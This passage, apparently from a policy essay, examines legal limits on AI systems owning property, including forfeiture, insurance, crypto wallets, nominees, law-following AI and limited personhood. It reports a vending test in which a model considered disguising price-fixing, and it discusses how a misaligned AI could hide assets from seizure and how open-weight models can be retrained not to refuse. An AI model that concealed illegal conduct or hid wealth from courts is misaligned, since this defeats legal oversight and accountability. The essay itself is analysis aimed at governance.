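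Insurers usually refuse to pay for harm that the customer causes on purpose, which is the harm that people fear most from a misaligned system. A legislature could make them pay the victim anyway and let them recover what they can from the owner. Britain's motor insurance system can compensate a pedestrian even when a driver hit him deliberately. But no insurer could cover a disaster that killed a million people, and the prospect of higher premiums would not deter an AI system planning one. Insurance is mainly a remedy for accidents and for firms that try to avoid liability.

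### Freezing and forfeiture

A court can freeze property during a case and forfeit it to the state afterwards. In a 2025 paper that Brensing quotes, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh argue that AI agents could be persons only if they had assets in their own names that a court could seize. But courts can take property without knowing who owns it. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, as it did with the 422 casks of wine, and nobody has to be convicted. Forfeiture is therefore one of the few powers that would work against a memberless LLC or an AI system whose maker has disappeared.

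The threat of forfeiture deters rich AI systems better than poor ones. Suppose a fraud would bring in 2 million dollars, with a 30% chance that the court finds out and takes the proceeds and everything the system has saved. With savings of 10 million, the system loses 1.6 million on average (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6). With savings of 1 million, it gains 1.1 million. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that property gives an AI system a reason to behave, as long as the court takes property only for breaking the law. If a government confiscated AI-held wealth whenever it liked, obeying the law would not protect a system's savings.

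Cryptocurrency is the main way an AI system could keep its property from being seized. The FBI recovered most of the bitcoin that the American company Colonial Pipeline paid to hackers in 2021, but only because it had obtained the private key, which it may not be able to do in the next case. A careful AI system would also avoid the dollar-pegged coins that their issuers can freeze. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring any AI system with more than, say, 50,000 dollars to keep the money with a bank or another custodian that obeys court orders. Moving the money to a private wallet would then be illegal, even before the system bought anything harmful.

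Courts may also be too slow, since a judge may need days to freeze an account that an AI agent can empty in a second. Banks could delay unusually large transfers from AI-run accounts for a day, which would rarely hurt an honest business.

### AI systems that refuse to break the law

All of these limits rely on people to notice what an AI system is doing. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers build the limit into the system. AI agents would have legal duties of their own and would refuse instructions to break important laws, even from their owners. An agent could have duties without rights, so the proposal is compatible with a ban on personhood.

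An agent of this kind would be hard to use to commit crimes. If the founder of a shell company told it to bribe an official, it would refuse, as some human employees would. Unlike the other limits on the list, this protection would work whether the money was in a company, a wallet or a nominee's account.

Getting AI systems to refuse to break the law depends on training that does not yet work reliably. In the vending tests, one model called price-fixing illegal and later considered disguising it. Even a low failure rate could lead to many violations. If a model broke the law in one decision out of 10,000 and made 40 decisions a day in each of 10,000 companies, it would break the law about 40 times a day in total. A person who wanted an agent that would break the law could also take a model whose code and parameters are public and retrain it not to refuse.

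Gradual disempowerment involves no crime, so an AI system could take part in it without breaking the law. The system could also lobby to change the laws it has to follow. The Future of Life Institute wants to prevent a different problem at the design stage. In its Pro-Human AI Declaration, quoted in the forum post *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, the institute asks developers not to build AI systems that would deserve personhood.

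### Limited personhood as a precaution

Brensing, who founded a project on rights for advanced AI systems, argues instead that governments should give future AI systems a limited legal status before they need it, because nobody can be sure whether those systems will be conscious or whom to blame for what they do. In his design, an AI system acts through an operating company that may pursue only a stated purpose, and a holding company that humans control owns the operating company. He says a pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development.

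If the operating company existed to translate medical records and the AI system began buying political advertising, the system would exceed the company's purpose, and the humans at the holding company could shut it down. The AI system would never hold title to anything. This arrangement is so close to Delaware's AIC that "personhood" is a slightly misleading name for it, and most of the state bans would probably allow it.

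The design's weak point is the holding company. Brensing says this is where humans are ultimately liable, but a holding company normally has limited liability. If it has 1,000 euros, the humans behind it can lose only 1,000 euros. It would need minimum capital or insurance, just as an AIC's member must keep the AIC adequately funded. Brensing also expects AI systems to earn trust and gain more freedom over time. Hoel and Aguirre would see that as the start of their slippery slope, and they have a point, because a scheme that is expected to expand creates a group of companies with an interest in expanding it.

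### How the limits apply to each route

An AI system can hold property in its own name, through a company or other entity it runs, in a wallet that only it can open, or through a human nominee. Few of the legal limits work well against all four arrangements.

| Limit | Title in the AI's name | AI-run entity | Wallet | Human nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on personhood | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
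| Ban on AI managers | No effect | Blocks formal appointments only | No effect | No effect |
| Registered human in control | Works if she can stop payments | Works if she can stop payments | Works only if she also has the key | Nominee may pose as the controller |
| Disclosure of beneficial owners | Little effect | Exposes an entity with no human owner, if the rule covers it | No effect | Reveals only the nominee |
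| Identity checks | Strong at banks | Strong at careful banks | Apply when coins become dollars | Nominee passes |
| Caps on holdings | Work if copies count together | Work if linked companies count together | Hard to enforce | Hard to detect |
| Bars on politics and computing | Work if sellers check | Work if sellers check | Weak where sellers accept coins anonymously | Weak |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays for accidents | Pays for accidents | Hard to enforce | Pays if the nominee insures |
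| Freezing and forfeiture | Strong at banks | Strong at banks | Needs the key or the coin's issuer | Strong, once someone finds her |
| Law-following design | Works if training holds | Works if training holds | Works if training holds | Works if training holds |
| Limited personhood | Offers a company instead | Works while the holding company has money | No effect | No effect |

The ban on AI personhood is the only one of these limits that several states have passed, but it blocks the one route to ownership that is already closed to every AI system. Wallets are the hardest to limit, because the law has fewer ways to deal with a program than with a human nominee. A nominee is hard to find, but she can go to prison and she can change her mind.

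### Enforcement across borders

According to *From Slaves to Synths?*, if one country made AI systems legal persons, others would probably recognise them. Utah's law addresses this by forbidding courts to "recognize" AI personhood as well as to grant it. Idaho's law forbids only granting it, so a lawyer could argue that an AI system made a legal person abroad remains one in Idaho. This difference may matter little in practice, because an AI system buying a ranch in Utah would do so through a company it had formed. Under the internal affairs rule, Utah would normally accept that company on the terms set by the law of its home state or country.

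Brakel reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026, while admitting that AI systems acting on their own judgment carry real risks. Other governments cannot stop Argentina from registering such companies, but they can decide what a foreign company must prove before it opens a bank account, rents servers or buys land in their territory. The United States has unusual power because most international payments in dollars pass through American banks. If those banks refused any company that could not name a human in control, a registry that sold anonymity would be much less useful to AI systems.

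A single American state has less power, and the federal government may take some of it away. President Trump set up a task force in December 2025 to sue states over their AI laws, according to KBIA, although the sponsor of Missouri's bill says the bill does not go against the president's wishes. Banking and securities rules are also mostly federal. The most effective limits would therefore have to come from Congress or federal regulators.

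### The cost to ordinary automated business

Most software that handles money does useful, routine work, such as paying wages, rebalancing pension funds and blocking stolen credit cards. If Ohio's ban on AI systems managing bank accounts covered these programs, it would hurt many harmless firms. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce told senators that unclear definitions in that state's bill would invite lawsuits and discourage investment, according to KBIA. A business lobby can be expected to object, but the chamber is probably right that the definitions are unclear.

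Registration could be expensive too. A firm might start 5,000 AI agents in a day, most of which run for a few minutes, and requiring a separate entry and a separate human for each would be unworkable. The firm could instead register once and give its agents temporary credentials, each with a spending limit, as in the A-corp proposal.

A better definition would depend on what the system can do with money. Payroll software pays a list of people that a human approved. The danger comes from systems that can choose whom to pay and why, and can spend large sums before anyone checks. A legislature could apply the stricter limits only to systems of this second kind that handle more than a set amount, perhaps 100,000 dollars. This would exempt payroll software and most small shops. Firms would then keep some systems just below the threshold, so it should apply to the combined total for all systems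 under one controller.

### Would bans push AI assets out of sight?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez support the AIC partly because they think a ban would drive AI agents onto anonymous networks. AI Frontiers adds that denying agents legal status could make capable ones harder to influence, because they could not be rewarded or fined under the law. If they are right, a ban would leave courts with fewer assets to freeze and make the agents' activity harder for police to monitor.

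Some money would certainly move to avoid legal limits, but hidden money is worth less to its holder. An AI system that hides its wealth cannot openly lease a laboratory, employ people for years or sue a supplier who cheats it. It has to pay nominees, any of whom may steal the funds. People who expect AI systems to outcompete them worry about slow accumulation, but that depends on safe, public investment, which is difficult for a hidden owner. This argument is weaker for a misaligned system that wants a few million dollars for one attack, since it may never need to invest openly.

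A state could also address the objection by forbidding AI systems to own property while letting them run companies that humans own and insure. With this lawful alternative, ordinary firms would have little reason to hide their agents. An investigator who found a large sum controlled by a program with no human behind it could then treat that as grounds for freezing the money, without first showing what the program would have bought.
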